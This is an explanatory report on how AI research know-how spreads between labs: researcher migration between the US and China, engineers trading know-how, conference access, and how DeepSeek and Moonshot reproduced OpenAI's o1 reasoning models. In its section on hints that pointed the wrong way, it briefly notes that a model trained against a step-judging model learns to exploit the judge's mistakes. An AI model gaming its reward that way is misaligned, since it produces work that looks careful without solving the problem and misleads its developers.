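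These figures are inexact because OpenAlex seems to have merged some authors with others of the same name. The American affiliations it lists for DeepSeek's staff include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a maker of fuel cells. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although press profiles describe a career spent in China. Such mistakes exaggerate the share of staff with foreign experience, perhaps most in the Key Team, whose members have more publications to mix up with other people's. But OpenAlex wouldn't record a job abroad in which someone published nothing, which could easily happen at a secretive lab.

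Even an accurate list of foreign affiliations would reveal little about frontier methods. Most of the American institutions in the first study are universities, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear at all. Google appears once, as an author's current affiliation, so if the record is right, that person moved to Google rather than from it. Someone who spends a year at an American university can learn how to choose a research problem or run a careful experiment, but is unlikely to learn the data mixture of an unreleased model.

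People who never left China may still have learned from American companies. Microsoft has run a research lab in Beijing since the 1990s, and a Chinese student could work there for years without acquiring a foreign affiliation.

### How many stay in the United States?

Zegart and Johnston conclude that America trains researchers and then fails to keep them. Their data can't show this, because they only looked at people who had contributed to a Chinese company's papers. If America trained 100 Chinese researchers and 10 went home and joined DeepSeek, a study of DeepSeek would not include the 90 who stayed.

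In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) estimated how many leave the country by tracking researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in 2019. Their sample of 675 included 100 people who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

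The ten who went to China did unusually well. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. So even if few researchers return, a Chinese company can benefit greatly from hiring the right one.

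More recent cohorts may be more willing to leave. According to Economist figures reported in VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, the share returning from abroad was 12% in 2019 and 28% in 2025. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because their 100 researchers were already established in America by 2019 and many have since become professors there.

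The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, is a larger count of where researchers work. They traced the careers of 10,280 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the total. Of this group, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, as Stan (2026) reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. In 2022 the United States was well ahead, with 46% to China's 27%. Sheehan and Zhuang cite 42% and 28% for that year.

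Most of this change doesn't require anyone to have left an American lab. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 46% to 57%. The share of those graduates who were working in China rose from 57% to 69%, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Multiplying the two gives the share of all authors who studied in China and also worked there:

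- 2022: 0.46 × 0.57 = 26%
- 2025: 0.57 × 0.69 = 39%

If graduates had been no more likely to work in China in 2025 than in 2022, the 2025 figure would have been 0.57 × 0.57 = 32%. So about half of the 13-point rise came from having more authors with Chinese degrees. The rest came from both graduates who never left and those who returned, and these numbers don't separate the two.

All of these counts rely on people who publish, a serious limitation when studying secret methods. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in labs that publish little. An engineer who has spent three years on OpenAI's training runs may know far more about unpublished methods than a typical NeurIPS author but not appear in the sample.

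The same figures show that nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. A lab that treated its Chinese-born researchers as about to take its secrets to China would have been wrong about the great majority of Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, and a researcher who goes home for a better job has done nothing wrong. Sheehan and Zhuang also note that many of the high-profile American indictments of Chinese researchers from 2018 onwards collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Such treatment gives people a reason to leave and take what they know with them. Liang's move from a Taiwanese company to a Korean one came after a dispute about promotion.

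### From American labs to Chinese ones

Recruiters counted more than 30 senior AI researchers who returned to China from the United States in the year to April 2026, compared with fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). Recruiters have an interest in describing a busy market, and most of the returnees are not named. Their reasons for returning included pay, how quickly Chinese industry puts AI to use, and American immigration rules.

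In four of the best-known moves, researchers left Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The details come from NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push* and The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*.

| Researcher | Work in the United States | Work in China |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Research vice president at Google DeepMind | Leads research at Seed, the AI unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, from early 2025 |
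| Yao Shunyu | Senior researcher at OpenAI until September 2025 | Chief AI scientist at Tencent, the owner of WeChat, where he also heads the departments for language models and AI infrastructure |
| Zhou Hao | Researcher at Google DeepMind | Works on Alibaba's Qwen models |
| Tian Yonglong | Visual perception at Google DeepMind until May 2024, then image and other multimodal generation at OpenAI | Leads work at Tencent on models that combine images and language, from 2026 |

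The researchers' new jobs are similar enough to their old ones for unpublished knowledge to be useful. Tian worked on multimodal models at OpenAI, and TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) reports that Tencent put him in charge of its own. Wu and Yao are senior enough to decide which experiments get computing power. At that level, knowing what failed at Google or OpenAI could save a Chinese company a great deal of money.

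But the reports describe jobs and ambitions. None of them links any of the four researchers to a particular method at his new company or accuses anyone of taking secrets. Some of the work that made these researchers attractive was already public. Before he joined OpenAI, for instance, Yao was the lead author of the 2022 paper on ReAct, a way of getting a language model to alternate between reasoning and actions such as searching the web. Tencent could have used ReAct without hiring him, so it presumably wanted his judgement about what to build next.

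Outsiders would find it hard to get better evidence even if know-how had moved, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that none did. In Liang's case, experts could compare two manufacturing processes, and the chips were on sale. When a Chinese developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can inspect the model's architecture, but the weights don't reveal how the developer filtered its text or designed its reinforcement-learning tasks. If neither OpenAI nor Tencent publishes a method, nobody outside the two companies can see that they both use it.

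Once know-how reaches one Chinese lab, it may soon reach others. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed unit in about a year, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). They included Feng Jiashi, who had led Seed's research on visual models, and infrastructure specialists. If Seed learned unpublished Google knowledge about training models from Wu, some of those who joined Tencent may well have taken it with them.

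ChinaTechNews reports that Feng now heads Tencent's multimodal team, only months after TechNode reported that Tian had much the same job. They could lead different groups, or Feng could have replaced Tian. Either way, a later improvement in Tencent's multimodal models could come partly from know-how gained at OpenAI, ByteDance or Google, or from the people who were already at Tencent.

### Imported knowledge or home-grown skill?

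Some people think these returnees carry decisive know-how, and that China's progress depends on a few people who learned how frontier labs work. Others think Chinese labs now train their own staff and gain relatively little from abroad. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* takes a strong form of the second view, claiming that DeepSeek's team was "entirely educated in China". Zegart and Johnston's data contradict that claim, unless nearly all of the 49 American affiliations they found are errors.

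The dates count heavily against the idea that recruits from American frontier labs were necessary. DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model, in January 2025, before Yao or Tian had moved and at about the time Wu did. By the recruiters' count, fewer than ten senior researchers had moved in the preceding year. It is also quite possible that people are returning because Chinese labs have caught up. Sheehan and Zhuang write that researchers who wanted to work at the frontier had few opportunities in China five or ten years ago, but that Chinese companies can now offer them that work.

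The TEA laser is a reason to take the other view seriously. If visits and telephone calls could pass on the skill needed to build one, a single experienced recruit might help an AI lab a great deal, yet might not stand out in a count of 201 authors. But most of the methods needed to train a large model were in open papers by 2023. DeepSeek also released several language models before R1, so its engineers could develop much of the necessary judgement through their own training runs.

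The returnees' high pay is good evidence that companies expect to benefit from hiring them, but some people have gone further and concluded that the returnees' knowledge must be decisive. ChinaTechNews reports annual packages of up to 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, for elite specialists. That figure covers specialists in general, including those who moved between Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how much a lab would pay for knowledge from abroad. A research director can also earn a large salary for attracting and managing other good people.

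Foreign training has probably helped Chinese AI a good deal, mostly through general research skills learned in universities. There is much less reason to think that recruits from frontier labs brought the specific methods that let Chinese developers catch up. The question is more open for models released since 2025, because people with recent experience at Google and OpenAI now run large parts of ByteDance's and Tencent's research.

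### What American labs gain from China

Know-how also travels from China to the United States, and one of the ideas on which almost every current model depends was published from Beijing. In 2015 He Kaiming and his colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory there introduced ResNet, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. In an ordinary network, each layer replaces its input *x* with something new. A block in a ResNet instead computes a correction *F(x)* and adds it to the input, so that its output is

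*y = x + F(x)*.

If a block can't improve on its input, it can learn to make *F(x)* close to zero and pass the input along almost unchanged, so extra layers are much less likely to make the network worse. Transformers use the same kind of shortcut. Kaiming He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

Many people in American labs also studied in China. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, although the 483 included marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list, half the researchers in Meta's superintelligence unit were from China. In The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), Sheehan called the American AI industry "the biggest beneficiary of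 Chinese talent".

These figures measure how much American labs rely on people from China, not how much they learn from Chinese labs. Most of these researchers came as students and learned to train large models in America. There are far fewer reports of experienced staff moving from ByteDance or DeepSeek to an American frontier lab than of moves in the opposite direction.

American labs have less need to hire such people, because several Chinese developers publish much of their work. DeepSeek's V2 paper, for example, described a way of compressing the keys and values that a transformer stores for the text it has already processed. DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93.3% less memory to store these than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model did, a saving that makes a model much cheaper to run on long documents. Any engineer at Google or OpenAI could read the paper and try the method the same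 week.

Other researchers read DeepSeek's work. The median number of citations per author in Zegart and Johnston's data rose from 249 to 681 in a little over a year, which they attribute partly to how quickly the field absorbed DeepSeek's 2025 papers. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that American start-ups have also built products directly on Kimi and Qwen. Chinese companies can't learn the methods behind GPT-5 in comparable detail from a paper, so a researcher who has worked at OpenAI is more valuable to Tencent than one from DeepSeek would be to OpenAI.

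## What do rivals learn at conferences and in private talk?

Know-how can also pass between companies without anyone changing jobs, much as it passed through visits and telephone calls between the laser laboratories that Collins studied. The best account of why engineers help competitors comes from the steel industry.

Eric von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied American minimills, which melt scrap steel in electric furnaces. About 40 companies ran them. He interviewed managers, mostly by telephone, at the four largest, at six others he picked at random, and at Quanex, which others in the industry said behaved differently.

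Staff at all ten firms other than Quanex said they routinely traded know-how their companies regarded as proprietary, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer would meet people at conferences and remember who was good at what. When he later had a problem he couldn't solve, he rang one of them. She would answer if the information was useful but not vital to her own company, and if he seemed likely to be able to return the favour. Nobody kept a record of favours, but people who had received help felt strongly obliged to return it. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent their own staff to help a competitor set up unfamiliar equipment.

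Most of this know-how consisted of small improvements. One firm was testing a flatter furnace roof to speed up loading, and others had modified their rollers to produce better or different shapes. But one much more valuable secret earned a firm an extra $140 a ton, because no other minimill could roll a particular shape. Ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make at the time. The firm kept the method to itself for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

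Quanex said it had nothing to learn from minimills and that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, who normally kept their methods secret. In pilot interviews in other industries, von Hippel's group found that trading know-how was common among aerospace firms but rare or absent among companies that work with powdered metals. Because the practice varies by industry, it would be a mistake to assume that AI engineers trade know-how. The evidence is also self-reported, and von Hippel could not check it.

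### When does it pay to help a rival?

Suppose two firms each have one useful secret that the other lacks. In von Hippel's model, a firm earns *R* from a secret that its rival also has, and an extra *ΔR* from its own secret if it keeps that secret to itself. The table shows one firm's earnings from a single exchange, with *R* set at $3 million in the last two columns.

| What the two firms do | The firm earns | If *ΔR* is $1 million | If *ΔR* is $10 million |
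|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2*R* | $6 million | $6 million |
| Both keep quiet | *R* + *ΔR* | $4 million | $13 million |
| It shares, the rival keeps quiet | *R* | $3 million | $3 million |
| It keeps quiet, the rival shares | 2*R* + *ΔR* | $7 million | $16 million |

In a single exchange, a firm always earns more by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does. But these firms deal with each other repeatedly, and rivals soon stop sharing with one that takes without giving. If *ΔR*, the advantage a firm gives up by sharing, is $1 million, such a firm would earn $7 million the first time and $4 million the second, or $11 million in all. Two firms that kept sharing would earn $12 million each. Sharing pays in the long run if *R*, the value of the return favour, is greater than *ΔR*. If *ΔR* is $10 million, both firms do better by keeping quiet.

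Von Hippel thought most proprietary know-how meets this condition, because a competent rival could work it out with enough time and money. For example, one aerospace engineer was struggling to make a part precisely from a new composite material, and a colleague at a rival firm told him how. Without that help, his firm would have kept scrapping many parts or found the solution itself.

Aerospace engineers stopped trading know-how with rivals when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract, because a rival would not have time to work out what it needed on its own. They started again after the contract was awarded. The value of keeping the same secret can therefore rise and fall within months.

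### How AI labs differ from steelmakers

Much of what an AI engineer knows is like the steelmakers' know-how. She may know why a group of chips keeps losing contact with the others, or which setting in a software library slows training down. A rival lab would probably solve the same problem in a week or two, so telling a friend there does her own lab little harm, and the friend then owes her a favour.

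If a new way of training AI systems to reason could put a lab six months ahead in a market worth billions of dollars, a rival's engineer is unlikely to offer anything as valuable in return. The model therefore predicts that engineers at frontier labs will trade fixes quite freely but keep quiet about the most valuable insights, especially just before a major launch.

It also predicts that followers will hear less than frontier labs do, because they usually have less to offer in return. But they may still hear things second-hand. Some minimill managers avoided sharing information with direct competitors, but knew they couldn't control what other people did with it. Von Hippel pointed out that a firm can use secrets it has learned from others in its own trades, since the recipient doesn't care who discovered them.

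The model's assumption that the firm decides what to share fits AI less well. At a party, the engineer decides, and her interests may differ from her employer's. An impressive answer could earn her respect or even a job offer, while the lab bears nearly all the loss. Von Hippel recognised that individuals have their own motives, but noted that nobody wants to hire someone who betrays an employer's vital secrets. This should make engineers careful, but only if others are likely to find out who talked.

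Managers at the minimills knew about the trading and approved of it. In some of the other industries, engineers seemed to trade partly in secret. If a frontier lab forbids such conversations, its researchers might stop having them, or they might just hide them from managers.

### Does meeting in person spread knowledge?

People who are interested in each other's work tend to arrange meetings, so companies whose staff meet often may share knowledge for reasons unrelated to the meetings. Several studies have found ways around this problem, but none concerns AI labs.

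Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, used smartphone location data from 2016 and 2017 to follow about 51,500 workers at Silicon Valley companies that file patents. They counted a meeting when workers from two different buildings each spent at least ten minutes in the same map square, about 152 metres across, during the same half hour. They checked whether companies whose workers met more often also cited each other more in patent applications filed about six months later.

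Atkin and colleagues separated chance meetings from arranged ones by measuring how often workers at neighbouring businesses met. If people who work near Apple and people who work near Google tend to eat in the same part of town, staff from unrelated businesses next door to each company will meet there too. Because those neighbours have no interest in Apple's or Google's patents, how often they meet indicates how often geography alone brings Apple and Google staff together. The researchers excluded neighbours whose industries cited or supplied each other, as well as meetings within five kilometres of either company. They estimated that a 25% fall in meetings would reduce citations by 7.9%.

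Nobody observed an actual conversation, however. A square that size is about the size of a city block, so two phones in it could belong to people who never saw each other. Atkin and colleagues also couldn't tell whether meetings led companies to cite more work in total or just to cite different companies.

A cancelled meeting provides more direct evidence about conferences. In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already complete, so the planned papers were known. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) compares what happened to them with what happened to papers from earlier years and from a similar meeting that went ahead. The comparison covers 29,142 papers in all.

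The cancellation made a paper about five percentage points less likely to be cited within four years. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that holding the meeting raises the chance of a citation by about 40%, which implies a rise from roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. Less established authors seem to have gained mainly because presenting helped them improve their papers. Better-known authors gained citations from people who attended the same session.

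A companion study found that the cancellation made participants 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant. These lost collaborations may matter more for unpublished know-how than the citations do, because von Hippel's engineers relied on contacts they had made at conferences when they later needed help.

*Bar Talk*, a 2023 paper by Michael Andrews, examines a much less formal kind of contact through what happened to invention when American states banned alcohol in the early twentieth century. The bans closed saloons in counties that had allowed them, but changed little in counties that had already outlawed them. According to Andrews's summary in a Cato Institute brief, patenting in the counties that lost their saloons fell by 13% to 35% relative to the others, then roughly recovered within five or six years.

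Other patterns in the data suggest that the loss of a meeting place caused the fall. Patenting hardly changed among women, whom the saloons had shut out, and it fell further in places that had employed more bartenders per person. Failed referendums on prohibition had no effect. Inventors who had patented before the ban kept working with their old partners but struggled to find new ones. But Andrews measured how much people invented, and an inventor can find encouragement or a new partner at a bar without learning any company's secrets.

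*(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* comes closer to measuring know-how, because it recorded which technologies companies used. The study followed 251 start-ups that were randomly assigned office space in a large shared building. A start-up was more likely to adopt a web technology that a nearby company already used, but this effect disappeared beyond about 20 metres.

All of these studies find that personal contact matters, but like the patent studies of hiring, they mostly tracked knowledge that was already public. Contact could matter more for unpublished methods, since rivals have few other ways to learn them. But people also have good reason to keep quiet about such methods. The results could therefore overstate or understate how much AI know-how spreads through conversation.

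### Secrets at San Francisco parties

For AI, the evidence is mostly testimony. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that anyone who wanted the labs' algorithmic secrets could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows" instead of mounting an elaborate spying operation. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and could pass many of them on in a short conversation.

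Aschenbrenner had worked at a frontier lab, so he was well placed to know how freely its researchers talked. But he was also arguing for much stricter security, which gave him a reason to emphasise the worst cases. He mentioned detailed rumours in San Francisco about the labs' advances, but these may have been wrong.

Suppose a researcher hears over dinner at NeurIPS that a rival has found a better way to reward a model for correct proofs. The story could be true, out of date or someone's guess. If her own lab adopts a similar method three months later, the rumour may have prompted it, or the team may have found the method through its own experiments or a published paper. She might not know which, and even a sincere account from her couldn't establish how much time the rumour saved.

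People are also much more likely to tell stories about a secret that slipped out than about an engineer who revealed nothing. Many reliable stories would prove that leaks happen, but wouldn't show how common they are or how much of a follower's progress they explain. A lab would need a before-and-after record of its research plans to show that, like the record that could show what Meta's recruits added.

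Being easy to tell may not be enough to make a secret leak. Aschenbrenner himself compares AI labs with quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade in financial markets. Several people told him that in an hour they could give a competitor enough information to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. He concluded that AI labs could too, and estimated that perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, although more need to know the general idea.

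Von Hippel's model suggests why AI labs may find secrecy harder than trading firms do. A trading strategy can lose nearly all its value once a competitor uses it, so *R* is close to zero and nothing the competitor shared in return would make up for the loss. A training method still improves both labs' models when two labs share it. AI researchers therefore have more to gain from swapping methods than traders have from swapping strategies, even if the researchers should still keep their best methods to themselves.

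### Who can get to the conference?

Governments and conference organisers can affect these conversations by deciding who may attend. In March 2026, NeurIPS published a rule that appeared to bar papers from anyone at an organisation under American sanctions, including Huawei and SMIC. The China Association for Science and Technology responded by ending its funding for travel to the conference, as Baptista reported in *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*. It also said it would stop counting NeurIPS papers as qualifying work in its funding programmes. The China Computer Federation urged researchers not to submit papers or help run the conference, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*.

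NeurIPS reversed the rule within days and said it had made a mistake in issuing it, Baptista reported. It had meant to exclude only people and organisations on a sanctions list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, according to The Wire China (2026). The dispute still had consequences in April, by which time some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee the review of papers. The loss of travel money probably matters more to university researchers than to engineers at ByteDance or Tencent, whose employers can pay. Its effect on attendance will not be clear until the conference in December 2026.

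The effect of visa limits is harder to see. According to InfoCom, the United States has for years restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to China's military. But the share of US-based AI researchers who earned their first degree in China rose by four percentage points in the Carnegie Endowment's latest count. Recent restrictions may not show up in that count yet, because many of these researchers decided to move years ago, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*. The count also records where authors work, not whether they attended the conference, so a researcher in Beijing who couldn't get a visa would still appear in it if a co-author presented the paper.

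NeurIPS (2026) has split its 2026 conference between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, so a researcher who can't enter the United States may still be able to attend. But it guarantees only one place for each paper in its core tracks, and can't promise presenters their first choice of city. If most staff from American labs go to Atlanta and most from Chinese labs go to Sydney, they could still read the same papers but would have far fewer chances to talk to each other.

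## How far can a follower get on a public hint?

A researcher who can't travel to a conference can still read a rival's launch announcement, watch talks by its staff and follow their posts on social media. This breaks no contract and requires no hiring. The best-documented example of followers using such hints is the spread of reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent one, in September 2024 and kept the method to itself. Just over four months later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released models they considered comparable, and papers on how they made them.

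### The Q* reports

The first public clue came in November 2023, ten months before o1. Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board to warn of a powerful discovery, shortly before the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, according to Hetzner (2023) in Fortune. OpenAI called the project Q*. An anonymous source told Reuters that the model could solve certain mathematical problems if it had vast computing resources, according to NDTV. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reports that a source told The Verge the board never received one.

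A follower who believed the reports could infer that OpenAI was working on mathematical reasoning and that some of its staff were excited by the results. The focus on mathematics was also a small clue to the method, because a program can check many mathematical answers, which makes the subject convenient for reinforcement learning.

The reports revealed almost nothing else about the method, so people guessed from the name. One popular theory was that Q* combined Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action a system could take, with A*, a classic algorithm for finding the shortest route through a set of possibilities. A follower who took this theory seriously would have started work on search algorithms with little evidence beyond the name.

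### What OpenAI gave away with o1

OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September 2024, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, was a much better hint. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and that the training was "highly data-efficient". Two graphs showed o1's accuracy rising smoothly with more training and with more time to think. The announcement also included several examples of reasoning by o1-preview, an early version of the model.

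OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the problems the model trained on or what it was rewarded for. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning behind each answer, and OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their own models on it.

A careful reader could still learn a good deal. The graphs suggested that a follower could expect steady gains from a larger reinforcement-learning run, and the remark about data suggested that the follower might not need an enormous collection of worked solutions. In the examples, the model tried an approach, identified a mistake and started again within one continuous piece of text.

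OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. Single answers therefore accounted for 62 of the 81 points by which o1's best score exceeded GPT-4o's. A follower could reasonably work on improving single answers first and add ranking later. But the scores didn't rule out that OpenAI had used a search algorithm during training.

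### Talks, podcasts and posts

OpenAI's staff soon added a little to the announcement. On 4 October OpenAI posted a talk, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), in which three people who had worked on o1 described how reinforcement learning had taught the model to break problems into smaller steps and correct its errors. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article comparing R1 with Kimi k1.5, also notes that OpenAI disclosed little but that team members confirmed the use of reinforcement learning. That confirmation was still useful to a follower, because it made the announcement less likely to have exaggerated the role of reinforcement learning.

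Other remarks were easier to misread. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduced o1 as combining language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used tree search to help choose its moves, exploring many possible continuations before committing to one. Lightman was also the lead author of a 2023 OpenAI paper on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Anyone who put these facts together had good reason to try both tree search and process reward models.

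Some social media posts contained even less information. In August 2024 Altman posted a photograph of strawberries, which many people took as a reference to Strawberry, OpenAI's code name for the project. Rivals may have inferred from the photograph that a launch was near, but an engineer couldn't have used it to choose an experiment.

### The rush to copy o1

The earliest attempts to reproduce o1 copied what people could see of it. One of the first, g1, prompted an existing model to reflect on its work and propose several solutions. Thinking Claude used more detailed prompts. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a December 2024 survey of how to reproduce o1, says that neither project had tested its prompts on reasoning benchmarks. Those tests matter because a prompt can make a model's answers look like o1's without making them more accurate.

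University teams knew they were at a disadvantage. In October, *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) said that matching o1's performance was not its main goal, because the team had little information and few resources. In November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) described training a model on o1's outputs. This method, called distillation, can copy a model's skill without revealing how its developer produced it. Distillation, rather than public hints, could explain much of the followers' progress.

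Companies had more results but explained less about their methods. By December, Moonshot had released k0-math, Alibaba QwQ, and DeepSeek an early version of R1, but the survey left them out of its comparison because their techniques weren't public. *Part 2* scored several projects for openness. It gave k0-math 16 points, another company's model, Skywork o1, 0, and its authors' own two projects 76 and 79. The two high scores were self-assessments, but the survey's omission of the same companies supports the low ones. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which of these models came from a rediscovered method and which from training on o1's answers.

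The survey also shows what informed outsiders believed three months after the announcement. It divided o1 into four parts: a good starting model, a way to reward it, a search procedure and a learning procedure. DeepSeek and Moonshot soon published methods that used no explicit search procedure.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot did it

DeepSeek and Moonshot both announced their models on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1. Lambert calls DeepSeek's R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication" in *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models.

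DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The company gave its existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, problems with answers that a program could check. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The content of its reasoning did not affect the reward.

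The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. Answer *i* receives the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where *r*ᵢ is its reward. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, gets it right four times, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how much a single update can change the model. An older algorithm, PPO, normally uses a second neural network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average,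 which saves memory and computation.

According to the January 2026 version of DeepSeek's paper, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, about the same as o1's 74%. Its answers grew longer, although DeepSeek had not told it to write more, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. The text was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the final R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning, then put it through further rounds of training.

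Moonshot had worked towards k1.5 in stages, with k0-math in November and a model that could reason about images in December, according to Wallstreetcn's *Reinforcement learning scaling new paradigm born* (2025). *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind the model and cites OpenAI's work on o1. A search algorithm explores a tree of possible reasoning steps, judges which branches look promising and returns to an earlier point when one fails. All those steps and judgements can be written in order as one long text, so a model that can write a long enough text could learn to do the searching itself, without a separate program to manage the tree. OpenAI's printed examples looked very much like this kind of text.

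Unlike R1-Zero, k1.5 was trained on examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning. Neither team used tree search, process reward models or the value network that PPO uses. Because the two companies reached the same broad method with different recipes, they probably weren't working from one leaked document, but they could have followed the same public hints.

Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5* described Moonshot's model of that name as the first from outside OpenAI to match the full o1. This claim rests mainly on Moonshot's own tests. Moonshot did not release the model's weights, so outsiders couldn't examine k1.5 as thoroughly as they could R1.

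### How much more a published method gives away

DeepSeek's paper contains much of what OpenAI had held back. Some of the training settings below come from the January 2026 version.

| | What OpenAI disclosed about o1 at launch | What DeepSeek disclosed about R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of training | Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought | The same, with the stages in order |
| What earns a reward in reasoning tasks | Nothing | A correct answer in the right format |
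| Algorithm | Nothing | GRPO, with its equations |
| Settings for R1-Zero | Not applicable | 32 questions per step, 16 answers to each, 10,400 steps, and the learning rate |
| Failed approaches | Nothing | Process reward models and tree search |
| Model weights | Nothing | Released |

On 18 February 2025, 29 days after R1, another team released Open-Reasoner-Zero, which Lambert describes as a minimalist replication and the first public code and training data for a run of this kind. Comparing those 29 days with the 130 between o1 and R1 is a poor way to measure how much publication sped up the work, because a minimalist replication is a much easier target than a product that competes with o1, and the team may have started before January.

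Later developers knew the method but still had to work out many details. If the model gets a question right every time, or wrong every time, all its answers earn the same reward and GRPO cannot use them to improve the model. Lambert notes that many teams test their questions in advance and keep those the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. Others had to fix small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model, because these made training unstable. OpenAI's announcement included none of this, and each problem could waste an expensive training run.

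### Hints that pointed the wrong way

DeepSeek tried both techniques that discussion of o1 had made attractive, but abandoned them early in R1's development. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects unfolded, summarises DeepSeek's reasons.

For process reward models, DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder still to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. If a second model judges the steps, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and might write steps that look careful but don't help to solve the problem. The developer then has to keep retraining the judge, which takes computing power and complicates the process.

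Tree search also depended on a second model to estimate which unfinished answers were worth continuing. DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough one, so its language model couldn't keep improving through its own searches as AlphaGo's successors had. Text is harder to search than a board game because a language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from many thousands of possibilities.

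The public hints were too vague to rule out either technique, and DeepSeek's attempts at both were expensive failures. The hints may not have prompted those attempts, since other researchers had already published work on both techniques and DeepSeek might have tried them anyway. OpenAI may still have used the techniques, which might have worked for a lab with a better judge or more computing power.

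DeepSeek published its failures, so other followers could learn some of what had not worked. A team that read the paper in January 2025 could put off both techniques without first testing them itself.

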